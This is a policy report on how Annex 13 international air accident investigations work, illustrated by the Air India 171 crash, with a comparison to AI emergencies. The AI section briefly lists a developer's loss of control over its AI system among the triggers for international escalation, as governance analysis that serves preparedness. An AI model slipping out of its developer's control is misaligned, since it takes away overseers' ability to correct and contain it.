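# International air accident investigation and whether it could work for AI emergencies

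## What is an international air accident investigation, and why compare AI with it?

An international air accident investigation is an official inquiry into an aircraft crash or near-crash that concerns more than one country. For example, an airliner built in France, registered in Ireland and flown by a Turkish airline might crash in Brazil with passengers of thirty nationalities on board. Each of those countries would have reason to find out what happened, though some might also have reason to favor a particular answer.

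Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, sets out which governments do what after an international air accident. The state where the aircraft came down generally leads the inquiry. The states where the aircraft was registered and where its airline, designer and builder are based may send people to take part. The investigators look for causes in order to prevent future accidents, and leave guilt and compensation to others. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), the lead state should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months.

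### The Chicago Convention and ICAO

Governments signed the Convention in Chicago on 7 December 1944, during the Second World War. It came into force on 4 April 1947, after 26 of them had ratified it. Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (UK Treaty Series, 1953) recognises every state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The accident rules follow the same principle, so the state where the wreckage lies leads the investigation.

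The Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states, each with one vote in its Assembly. Every three years the Assembly elects a smaller governing body, the ICAO Council, which had 21 members under the original treaty and has 36 today. The Council must include the states most important to air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and states from every major region of the world. It adopts the annexes and can rule on disputes between states, though members may not vote on their own disputes. ICAO does not normally investigate crashes. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its officials join an inquiry only when the state in charge asks for them, and then mostly as observers or to clarify the rules.

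The treaty itself covers accident inquiries in a single article. Article 26 applies when an aircraft of one member state has an accident in another's territory, and the accident either involves death or serious injury or indicates a serious technical defect in the aircraft or in navigation facilities. The state where the accident happened must open an inquiry, let the state where the aircraft is registered appoint observers, and send that state the report and findings. It must also follow the procedure that ICAO recommends, but only "so far as its laws permit".

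The Convention covers only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", which includes any aircraft used in military, customs or police services. If an air force transport crashes abroad, the treaty therefore doesn't apply, even if every passenger is a civilian, and the governments concerned have to agree on another basis for the inquiry. This gap mattered in 2010, when a Polish air force jet crashed near Smolensk, Russia, killing Poland's president. Under Article 89, the Convention also does not restrict the freedom of action of states affected by war, whether they are fighting or neutral.

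### How an annex binds a state

Article 26 is short and leaves open many questions that a working investigation must answer, such as who guards the wreckage and who may read the draft report. The drafters left these details to annexes, which ICAO can change without amending the treaty. Specialists worked out the first accident rules at meetings in 1946 and 1947, and ICAO's Council adopted them as Annex 13 on 11 April 1951. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), is the thirteenth and incorporates 19 amendments. On 27 March 2026, ICAO announced that the Council had adopted a twentieth amendment, on conflicts of interest, which will apply from 23 November 2028.

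Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council, currently 24 of 36 states, must vote for an annex or an amendment to one. The Council then submits the text to every member state. The text takes effect after three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states, currently 97 of 193, register their disapproval in that time. The nineteenth amendment shows the usual pace. The Council adopted it on 18 March 2024, it became effective on 22 July, and most of it applied from 28 November. States had until 26 November 2026 to prepare for the part that extends the annex to certain remotely piloted aircraft.

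An annex contains standards and recommended practices. A *standard* is a rule whose uniform application ICAO regards as necessary for safe or regular air navigation, while a *recommended practice* is one it regards as desirable. States "will conform" to the first, which uses the word "shall", and "will endeavour to conform" to the second, which uses "should". For example, if an airliner narrowly avoids a collision, the state where it happened must investigate, because the standard covers serious incidents to aircraft of more than 2,250 kg. For a light two-seater, an investigation is only recommended.

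A state may depart from even a standard without anyone's permission, though on paper it must disclose the difference. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it necessary to have a different rule of its own, must notify ICAO. After an amendment it has 60 days to do so, and the Council then informs all the other states.

Lawyers and governments have described the resulting obligation in different ways. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which prepared the EU's position on the twentieth amendment, treats standards and recommended practices as binding on all member states once they are in effect. The signature pages of the 1944 treaty include an unsigned reservation for Panama that treats the technical annexes as recommendations only. In practice, a standard binds a state unless the state gives notice in time that it will depart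 from it. In most countries, the rules also need national legislation before investigators can rely on them. EU states, for example, work under a 2010 regulation that takes account of Annex 13.

When the Council adopted Annex 13 in 1951, it also passed a resolution, which ICAO still prints in the foreword, on how the annex relates to Article 26 of the treaty. Under that resolution, states may deviate from any provision of the annex, but not from the three duties in Article 26: to hold an inquiry, to admit observers from the state of registration, and to send that state the findings. Much of what people admire in the aviation system goes beyond these duties. Only the annex gives the state that designed or built the aircraft a place in the inquiry and separates the search for causes from the search for blame, and a state can depart from those rules by notifying ICAO of a difference.

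### What an investigation authority is

An investigation authority is the public body that a state designates to investigate aircraft accidents and incidents. In the United States it is the National Transportation Safety Board, and in France it is the BEA. Under Annex 13, the authority must be independent of the state's aviation authorities and of any other body that could interfere with its work or objectivity. The Council made this requirement a standard only in 2016, 65 years after the first edition of the annex.

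Investigators need to be independent mainly from the regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and supervises airlines. A crash may have happened because the regulator approved something it should have refused, and an investigator employed by the regulator would then be investigating colleagues. Separate investigators can criticise the rules as freely as they criticise the pilot or the manufacturer.

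A prosecutor, by contrast, has to find out whether somebody broke the law and prove it. A court decides on guilt or damages and can enforce its decision. The investigation authority can do neither. Its work ends in a final report with safety recommendations, which are non-binding and by definition create no presumption of blame or liability. Under Annex 13, a "cause" is an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and identifying one does not imply fault. Investigators can therefore write that a pilot misread an instrument without finding that the pilot was negligent. A prosecutor and an investigation authority often want the same wreckage and recordings at the same time.

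The authority's remit also extends beyond crashes. Annex 13 defines an *accident* as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. A *serious incident* is one in which there was a high probability of an accident, and it differs from an accident only in its outcome. Investigators can learn as much about a faulty procedure from two airliners that miss each other by a few metres as from two that collide, and more of the people involved survive to be interviewed.

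### AI systems, AI incidents and AI emergencies

The AI systems discussed here are built around a *model*, a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model, so companies guard the weights of their best models closely. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers or a hospital that uses it to sort scans. While the system runs, the machines can store *logs and telemetry*, the closest AI equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorders. These are records of what people asked the system, what it produced, what actions it took and how the computers behaved.

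As in aviation, an AI emergency can involve several countries. A company in one state may train a model that a firm in a second state runs on computers in a third, harming people in a fourth. We can call them the developer, deployer, host and affected states. Annex 13 gives the states involved in a crash roles in the inquiry, but no treaty does this for an AI emergency.

There is also no full agreement on what counts as an AI incident. An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, drew up a definition as a basis for uniform reporting across countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces the group's definition of an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health,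 the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Under the group's definitions, an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard. Air investigators study near-misses too, so a wider definition is more useful for a comparison with aviation: an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it.

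Legislators have mostly chosen the narrower sense. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 has a category of "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that in most cases an event qualifies under either law only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury or property damage. In aviation, by contrast, a near-collision is reportable even if the aircraft never touch.

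An *AI emergency* is an AI incident so serious, and so widely spread across borders, that it calls for action by several states. Some policy work already uses the phrase. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), for example, describes "AI emergency response" as an area in which China is developing its own approach. The Global Biz Outlook article *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* proposes a useful definition, under which the event must exceed any single country's capacity to respond and counts even while AI involvement is only suspected. Including suspected cases is practical because, in the first hours, nobody may know whether an AI system, a human attacker or an ordinary software fault is causing a power grid to fail.

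Gomez and colleagues have tried to turn the idea into a test that an official could apply. Under their framework, the official assesses an incident against eight criteria, then escalates it internationally, alerts other states, or discards it as needing no international response. Some events are escalated immediately, even if no one has yet been harmed, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Otherwise, the harm generally has to be severe and require several countries to contain it. The researchers applied the framework to ten cases and classified five as requiring escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, two as alerts, and three as discards. One of the discards was the military use of AI to select targets, because the framework accepts the exclusions in existing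 law. The Chicago Convention similarly excludes military aircraft, and both exclusions remove some of the cases that states are most likely to quarrel over.

Someone still needs the authority to apply such a test. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a writer with a background in humanitarian relief, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. In aviation the question hardly arises, because a crash is obvious and Annex 13 already specifies which state must act.

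### Why people look to aviation

Aviation appeals as a model largely because these roles are assigned in advance. Countries don't have to negotiate after a crash over which of them is in charge, and the same rules apply to the United States, China and Russia. Gomez and colleagues count Annex 13 among the tested precedents for AI, alongside international rules on disease outbreaks and European rules on computer failures in banks, because it has states investigate near-misses without assigning blame. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already adopts a little of this approach, in that a company that reports a serious incident does not thereby admit wrongdoing. Interest in the model also comes from the need to prepare before a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules on AI may become politically possible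 only in a crisis, and a government that waits until then will have to work with whatever procedures already exist.

Aviation is an imperfect precedent. States took decades to build its rules and can opt out of most of them, and some investigations have failed when the governments involved suspected one another. This report examines how well Annex 13 has worked when trust was lacking, and what would carry over to a serious AI incident that affects several states: who would investigate it, who would hold the evidence, what kind of body could do the work, and whether rivals could do it together.

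## Which state investigates a crash, and what may the others do?

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad in western India. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground, where the aircraft hit a doctors' hostel.

The crash involved fewer governments than many do. India was the State of Occurrence, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator, because an Indian airline's Indian-registered aircraft crashed in India. The United States was the State of Design and the State of Manufacture for both the aircraft and its engines. Britain, Portugal and Canada had lost citizens. Even so, India had published no final report by late November 2026, more than 17 months after the crash. The case went through nearly every step in Annex 13, so it is a good example of what each rule requires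 and how much discretion it leaves to the state in charge.

### Securing the site and telling other states

The State of Occurrence has the first duty. Under paragraph 3.3 of the current edition, it must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody for as long as investigators need them. This includes keeping out thieves and unauthorised visitors, preventing further damage, and photographing or otherwise recording anything that might disappear.

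The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture can each ask that everything be left in place until their own representative has inspected it. The State of Occurrence must comply as far as practicable. It may still move wreckage to free people, prevent a fire or remove a danger to the public, and it can start collecting evidence before foreign investigators arrive. A photo caption in *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off before Air India Boeing* (Rose and Lewis, 2025) describes army engineers preparing to remove the wreckage in Ahmedabad on 14 June. The American team arrived a day later.

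Meanwhile, the authorities must notify other governments "with a minimum of delay". If a foreign aircraft has crashed, the State of Occurrence notifies the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture. It also notifies ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet. If the aircraft crashed in the state where it was registered, as in Ahmedabad, that state sends the same message to the others. The notice gives the type of aircraft, the place and time, the nationalities of crew and passengers, the number of casualties and any dangerous goods on board. A state may not delay the notice because some details are missing.

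The states that receive the notice then say whether they will send someone and, if so, who and when that person will arrive. They also supply what they know about the aircraft and crew, but if the State of Registry is leading the inquiry, they only have to do so when it asks.

The annex's notification list does not include the states whose citizens died, but India notified them anyway. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) sent the initial notice to the British, Portuguese and Canadian investigation authorities as well as to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to its preliminary report, AAIB's *Air India Crash Report* (2025).

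### Who leads on land, at sea and outside the treaty

Paragraph 5.1 puts the State of Occurrence in charge. That state appoints an investigator-in-charge, who has unrestricted control over the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic records. It may hand all or part of the work to another state or to a regional body, but only if both sides agree.

A different crash site could have put another state in charge. If the aircraft had crashed on its approach to Gatwick, Britain would have led the investigation, and India would have taken part as both the State of Registry and the State of the Operator. If it had crashed in the open ocean, India would have led, because paragraph 5.3 gives the investigation to the State of Registry when nobody can establish that a crash happened in any state's territory. The states nearest the scene must then give what help they can.

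If a crash happens in a state that has not joined the Chicago Convention and does not intend to follow the annex, ICAO only recommends that the State of Registry try to investigate together with the local government. If the State of Registry does not investigate, the task passes to the State of the Operator, then to the states of design and manufacture. If the local government will not cooperate, the investigating state should work with whatever information it has. Few crashes fall under this recommendation, since almost every state has joined the Convention.

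If a member state does not investigate a crash on its territory, a recommendation in paragraph 5.1.3 allows the State of Registry, or after it the operator's, designer's or manufacturer's state, to ask in writing to take over. If the State of Occurrence does not reply within 30 days, the requesting state should go ahead. According to a note to the paragraph, this does not necessarily give the requesting state access to the site, the wreckage or other evidence in the country, so the State of Occurrence can lose formal control of the investigation but keep most of the evidence.

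The Indian bureau has defended its position at home by citing Article 26 of the treaty. Its affidavit to India's Supreme Court, reported in The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), called the inquiry a "treaty-governed investigation" rather than a purely domestic one. This is only partly right, because Article 26 applies only to foreign aircraft, and Flight 171 was an Indian aircraft in India. The American right to take part therefore came from the annex and the 2025 Indian rules that implement it. Because states can opt out of the annex, the foreign role in a domestic crash has a weaker legal basis than the affidavit suggested.

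### Who may take part

The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, normally an investigator from their own investigation authority. Any of these states must appoint one if the lead state specifically asks it to take part and the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. A state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead state's request may also appoint a representative, though the lead state may limit that representative to the matters the state helped with.

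Companies can take part in the inquiry as advisers to a state's representative. The states of design and manufacture may appoint advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. For Flight 171, the NTSB's representative came to Ahmedabad with a team from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. All three organisations had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew the aircraft better than anyone in India could. Annex 13 puts advisers under the representative's supervision, and the representative under the control of the investigator-in-charge, to manage this conflict of interest.

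A state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries has much less access. It may appoint an *expert*, who has no right to take part in the investigation directly and mainly helps to keep victims' families informed, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *The AAIB’s role in aircraft accident and serious incident investigations overseas* (2025). The UK AAIB, which shares its initials with the Indian bureau, provides representatives or experts to 50 to 100 foreign investigations a year. The table compares the two positions under paragraphs 5.25, 5.27 and 6.3.

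| | Accredited representative of a state of registry, operator, design or manufacture | Expert of a state whose citizens died or were seriously hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the scene | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the wreckage | Yes | No |
| Witnesses | Obtains their information and suggests areas of questioning | No |
| Evidence | Full access to all relevant evidence, with copies of documents | Only facts that the lead state has approved for public release |
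| Recorder read-outs, tests and simulations | Takes part | No |
| Progress of the inquiry | Attends meetings, including those on causes and recommendations | Receives information |
| Submissions on any part of the inquiry | Yes | No |
| Draft final report | The state receives it and may comment | No right to see it |
| Published final report | Yes | Yes |

Even a full representative has no vote on the findings and no right to interview witnesses independently. A representative can see the evidence and argue about what it means, but the lead state decides what goes into the report.

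The lead state can also be more generous than the annex requires. According to NDTV's *Final Air India Crash Report Due In October*, the Indian bureau told the Supreme Court that its inquiry included experts and officials from countries whose citizens had died. This is somewhat reassuring, but Britain could have officials in Ahmedabad without being able to check the findings. The United States was the only foreign government whose role in the flight gave it a right to examine all the evidence.

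### Sharing data and reading the recorders

Most of the annex's rules on information require states to give it to the investigator-in-charge. Any state must provide relevant information it has if the lead state asks. A state whose airports or air traffic controllers served the flight must pass on what it knows without waiting for a request. If an aircraft flies on after an incident and lands in another country, the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must hand over the recordings on request. Those two states must also supply information about any organisation that may have influenced the flight, such as a maintenance company.

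States may share much less outside the inquiry. Accredited representatives and their advisers may not disclose its progress or findings without the lead state's express consent, and no state may circulate a draft report or investigation documents without that consent. Since 2020, a specific rule in the annex has required any state holding flight recorder data to give all of it to the lead state without delay and not to release it without permission. ICAO also recommends that states agree on the limits of disclosure before they exchange information.

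The one important exception is that representatives may report to their own governments so that those governments can take safety action. If the American team had found a dangerous defect in the 787 during the first week, the US regulator could have acted without waiting for an Indian report.

The lead state must also arrange the read-out of the flight recorders without delay. If it lacks a suitable laboratory, it should use another state's, considering the laboratory's capabilities, location and speed. ICAO's guidelines warn that airlines' standard replay equipment is inadequate for an investigation. A suitable laboratory can take apart a badly damaged recorder, read its memory without the original housing, filter the cockpit sound and check the data for errors. The guidelines also advise having someone from the state of manufacture or design present, because the data often reveal problems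 with the aircraft.

India's investigators downloaded the front recorder's memory at the bureau's laboratory in Delhi on 25 June 2025, 13 days after the crash. NTSB specialists took part, so the American government also saw the data from the start. India kept control of the most important evidence by keeping the recorders in the country.

The same month, ICAO offered India one of its investigators, though it normally waits for a state to ask. India at first declined, then admitted the investigator as an observer. An observer can reassure outsiders that the inquiry is following the rules, but has none of the rights of an accredited representative unless the lead state grants them.

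### The preliminary report

Under paragraph 7.4, the lead state must send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other states involved within 30 days of an accident to an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg. The lead state does not have to publish this report under that rule. However, a separate recommendation in paragraph 5.4.6 says that if an accident attracts heightened public attention, the authority should also publish a written preliminary report within 30 days, containing established facts and an account of progress.

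India published its preliminary report on time. Rose and Lewis reported on 11 July 2025 that the bureau had found that two switches controlling the engines' fuel supply were set to "cutoff" moments before the crash. The switches moved about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground, and both engines lost thrust. The bureau did not explain how or why the switches moved.

ICAO recommends early publication partly to keep the information in circulation as accurate as possible. In this case, publishing the movement of the switches probably also encouraged speculation, because it raised an obvious question about the pilots without answering it. A year later, according to Eastern Eye's *Air India crash probe enters final phase*, investigators complained that media speculation blaming the pilots had affected witnesses' cooperation. They could hardly have withheld that fact for a year, but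 an early report can make later work harder when it tells the public what happened without explaining why.

### Comments on the draft and the right to dissent

Before publishing a final report, the lead state must send a draft to the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture, and to any other state that took part. The airline and the manufacturer should also receive it, through their governments. Until the 2024 edition of the annex, states had 60 days to comment. They now have 30, and the lead state must extend the period to 60 if one of them says it needs more time.

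The lead state can either change the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comment to the published report. Attached comments must concern technical points on which the states could not agree, not wording. If India planned to publish a conclusion about the 787 that the United States thought wrong, the United States could not stop it but could require that the report include its technical objection. This gives the lead state a reason to settle disagreements before publication, since a technical rebuttal at the back makes a report less convincing.

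Losing citizens in the crash does not give Britain, Portugal or Canada a right to the draft report, though India may choose to consult them. In June 2026, shortly before the first anniversary of the crash, Chitra's *Air India 171 Crash Final Report Unlikely By June 12* reported that the British, American and European agencies had not received a draft. The American agency's answer was better evidence than the British agency's that India had not yet begun the consultation, because the American agency was entitled to a draft and the British agency might never have received one.

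### The final report, safety recommendations and ICAO's databases

The lead state must publish its final report as soon as possible and, "if possible", within 12 months. If the report takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing progress and any safety issues. The final report usually sets out the facts, then the analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions should cover both the immediate causes and underlying organisational failures. If significant new evidence appears after the investigation closes, the state that conducted it must reopen it.

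At any stage, the investigation authority must recommend preventive action that it considers urgent, without waiting for the final report. It can address these safety recommendations to foreign governments as well as its own. Other participating states may also issue recommendations after coordinating with the lead state. A state that receives one has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will not act. It must then track any action it takes.

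The lead state must send ICAO the final report on a crash involving an aircraft of more than 5,700 kg, and ICAO adds it to a public electronic library. ICAO also keeps a public database of *safety recommendations of global concern*, which address weaknesses that are likely to recur and could have serious consequences worldwide.

A third collection, the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP), holds standardised records of individual events. An entry includes the date and place, the aircraft model, the phase of flight and a code for the type of event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade association of the world's airlines. With common codes, analysts can find similar events in different countries without reading hundreds of reports in different languages. The entries are useful for counting and comparing accidents,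 but only a full report can explain how one happened.

### Where the Air India investigation stands

The expected date of India's final report has moved several times. In 2026, after ICAO adopted its latest amendment to the annex, The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes* still gave June as the expected month. By the first anniversary of the crash, the bureau had issued only an interim report. In July, it told the Supreme Court that it expected to finish investigating in about six weeks and to have a draft ready around October.

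According to the court filing, as reported in Claims Journal's *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (2026), investigators had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and conducted a "psychological autopsy" of a person not identified in the article. They were still waiting for an analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit, which they had retrieved only in late May, and had not finished assessing organisational factors. At least part of the delay therefore came from technical work.

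No final report had appeared by the end of October. James (2026) reports in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* that on 18 November India's solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, told the court that the report was two to three weeks away and that nobody had delayed it deliberately. To publish in early December and still give the United States its 30 days, India would have had to send out the draft by about the first week of November, unless the Americans replied early. A request for the full 60 days would delay publication further.

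Petitioners, including the lawyer Prashant Bhushan, want the Supreme Court to order an independent inquiry. On 28 July the judges postponed that decision until they could assess the bureau's findings, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Defers AI 171 Crash Probe Appeal*. The court could still order a second investigation if it finds the final report unconvincing.

One complaint concerns the cockpit recordings. The bureau told the court that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevents it from giving them to the public or to any outside committee. Annex 13 does require states to keep the audio from the public. But for other uses, such as court proceedings, it allows a designated authority to release recordings if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The Pioneer reported that the bureau based its refusal on India's own 2025 rules. The absolute ban on sharing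 recordings with a committee appears to come from those rules rather than from ICAO's.

The Foundation for Aviation Safety, a campaign group, made a second complaint in a letter of 27 August 2026. Its executive director, Ed Pierson, accused the bureau of ignoring about 100 non-public documents that the group had sent it. The group says the documents detail chronic failures in the aircraft's electrical and computer systems, according to The New Indian Express' *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026). Pierson called the bureau's failure to acknowledge them an "egregious breach" of the duty to gather and analyse all relevant information.

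If the documents describe such failures, investigators should examine them. But Annex 13 does not require an authority to acknowledge each piece of evidence publicly during an investigation, and the bureau's silence does not show that it ignored the material. The final report will be a better test of whether it did. If the report discusses the aircraft's electrical history and explains why it did or didn't matter, the complaint will be much weaker. If the report omits the subject, the American investigators will have had a chance to object, but the campaigners will not.

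### How often final reports appear

Outsiders cannot judge many accident investigations because states do not publish the final reports. States publish them for only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13, according to Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, quoted in a November Reuters article, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026). Searle called the figure unacceptable and saw no sign of improvement. Airlines have a direct interest in the missing reports, since a carrier flying the same type of aircraft elsewhere may need the lessons as much as the carrier that had the accident.

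The annex's wording partly explains why reports are late. Because the 12-month target applies only "if possible", a state can miss it for years without breaking the rule, as long as it keeps working and publishes its anniversary statements. India's report is late by the usual standard, but the delay alone does not breach the annex. A state that never publishes does violate the annex, but the annex sets no penalty.

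Other participating states have one limited remedy, a recommendation in paragraph 6.6.1. If the lead state publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, they can ask in writing to release their own statement, limited to the safety issues raised by the investigation. The lead state can block the statement by refusing. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the state that asked should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants.

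## Why is the search for causes kept apart from blame?

Investigators in the Air India case complained that speculation about the pilots had affected witnesses' cooperation. Annex 13 is meant to avoid this problem by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Paragraph 3.1 makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Paragraph 5.4.1 keeps the investigation separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings held for that purpose.

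ICAO added the rule on separate proceedings only in 1994, 43 years after the first edition of the annex, and strengthened it in 2010. The rule does not stop the police from investigating the same crash. ICAO's *Model Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation (AIG) Act* (2013), a template for national laws, explicitly leaves law enforcement free to do so. To prevent disputes over evidence, the annex suggests ways of sharing it. For example, a court official can carry the flight recorders to the laboratory, so they stay in the court's custody while investigators read the data.

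### Why fear of punishment hides causes

Wreckage and recorders show what an aircraft did, but often only people can explain why. A controller may be the only person who knows that two similar call signs confused her. If she fears prosecution or dismissal, she has good reason to say as little as possible. Investigators then never learn about the call signs, nobody changes them, and another controller can make the same mistake. A note in Annex 13 makes a similar point about records, saying that if authorities use them for purposes other than safety, people may stop speaking openly to investigators.

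Staying silent does the most harm after a near-miss, because the people involved may be the only ones who know it happened. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, a senior American air safety official, complained that the industry was wasting such events, even though each left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". Henning Christensen (2007), a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, quoted the remark in *Learning from Incidents*, a talk on the Danish reporting system.

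The main objection to separating the two is that fear of punishment also makes people careful. GAIN Working Group E, a panel of aviation safety specialists, presents arguments for and against this view. The American Law Institute argued that people who know they could be convicted for carelessness have an extra motive to think before acting. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall replied that negligent people are unaware of the risk they are taking, so the threat arguably cannot deter them. Their reply is convincing for a slip, such as a misheard instruction, but much weaker for a manager who knows that an inspection is overdue and postpones it to save money.

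Aviation aims for a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain accountable for recklessness and deliberate violations. One way to distinguish them is the substitution test, which is to consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, and the cause probably lies in the training, equipment or procedures.

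### Which records the annex protects

Annex 13 bars the lead state from releasing certain investigation records for purposes other than accident investigation unless an authority the state has designated makes an exception. These records include cockpit sound and video, air traffic control recordings, witness statements to the investigators, medical and private information, the investigators' analysis and the draft report.

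The protection has limits. It covers a cockpit recording from the moment of the accident, but a witness statement only once the investigation authority holds it. If a mechanic gives the same account to the police, the annex does not protect that version. It does not protect raw flight data either. Where possible, states must direct requests for records to the original source, so a court that wants an airline's maintenance log should ask the airline. Prosecutors can still build a case, but they have to find most of their own evidence.

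The designated authority, which may be a court, decides on exceptions by applying a *balancing test*. If someone wants a record for a criminal, civil or disciplinary case, the authority must first be satisfied that the case depends on a disputed fact that nobody can establish without the record. If so, it weighs the benefit of releasing the record against the harm. The factors it considers include whether the person concerned consents, whether names can be removed, and whether the record points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.

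Suppose a prosecutor wants a cockpit recording to prove that a captain ignored a warning. If the flight data already show this, the court rejects the request at the first step. If only the voices can show whether the captain noticed the warning, the court then weighs the benefit of releasing the recording against the harm.

A state may also apply the test once to a whole category of records and write the result into law. So India's refusal to give cockpit recordings to any outside committee could be compatible with the annex, as long as India weighed both sides when it made the rule.

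### Whether protection brings in more reports

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where in 1997 the freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. According to Christensen, the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously passed a law that requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report safety incidents and bars prosecutors and employers from using the reports to punish them. The reports are confidential, and an official who leaks one commits an offence.

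Danish law gives immunity only to people who report within 72 hours, and it excludes accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference. An employer can still retrain a controller, or remove one who is no longer competent, as long as the purpose is safety rather than punishment.

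Reports of operational incidents, the kind that pilots file, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen put the average at about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

Reports from air traffic controllers rose more sharply. GAIN Working Group E reports that Denmark's air traffic control provider, Naviair, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of serious incidents rose much less. All 15 earlier reports appear to have concerned aircraft that came too close together, and reports of that kind rose only to between 40 and 50. Most of the 980 reports concerned other kinds of event, which controllers had apparently not been reporting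 at all.

Even the threefold rise may not be due to immunity alone. Denmark introduced the duty to report at the same time, with a fine for not reporting. Naviair also briefed its controllers, let them report electronically and told them what investigators had learned. With no comparison group, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Cases in which people lost protection are more informative, because the duty to report did not change at the same time. The Danish drop after 1997 is one example. The Netherlands provides another. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, Moxon reported. Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers over the incident in 2000. Controllers then reported half as many incidents, according to the Dutch air traffic agency, cited by FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air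 traffic, had not seen a similar fall across the continent.

The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more generally, with reports increasing greatly under confidentiality, then falling or even stopping when legal proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) found that a programme for controllers in the United States also brought in far more reports than before. Because the programme was voluntary, a legal duty cannot explain the rise. The evidence is mostly simple before-and-after counts, often from organisations that favour protection, but it consistently links protection to more reporting.

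More reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. The Danish reports showed many cases of aircraft entering runways when they should not have, mostly in leisure flying and at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The runways probably became safer, though a fall in reports can also mean that people stopped reporting.

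### Where the separation fails

After a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in October 2001, an Italian court gave a controller and three administrators long prison sentences. FlightGlobal argued that such punishments taught aviation staff to "keep your head down". French prosecutors charged Continental Airlines and several people over the Concorde crash of July 2000.

In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Embraces ‘Urgent Need’ for ICAO Task Force on Judicial Interference* (2010), the campaign group's chief lawyer cited the Concorde case and accused prosecutors of endangering passengers by abusing their discretion. The foundation wanted to shield witness statements and admissions of error from criminal prosecution, except in extreme cases such as wilful misconduct, drug or alcohol abuse, or falsification.

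Annex 13 allows criminal cases to run alongside safety investigations. A prosecution can still discourage witnesses from speaking, because an air traffic controller who faces prison may not care which team collected the evidence.

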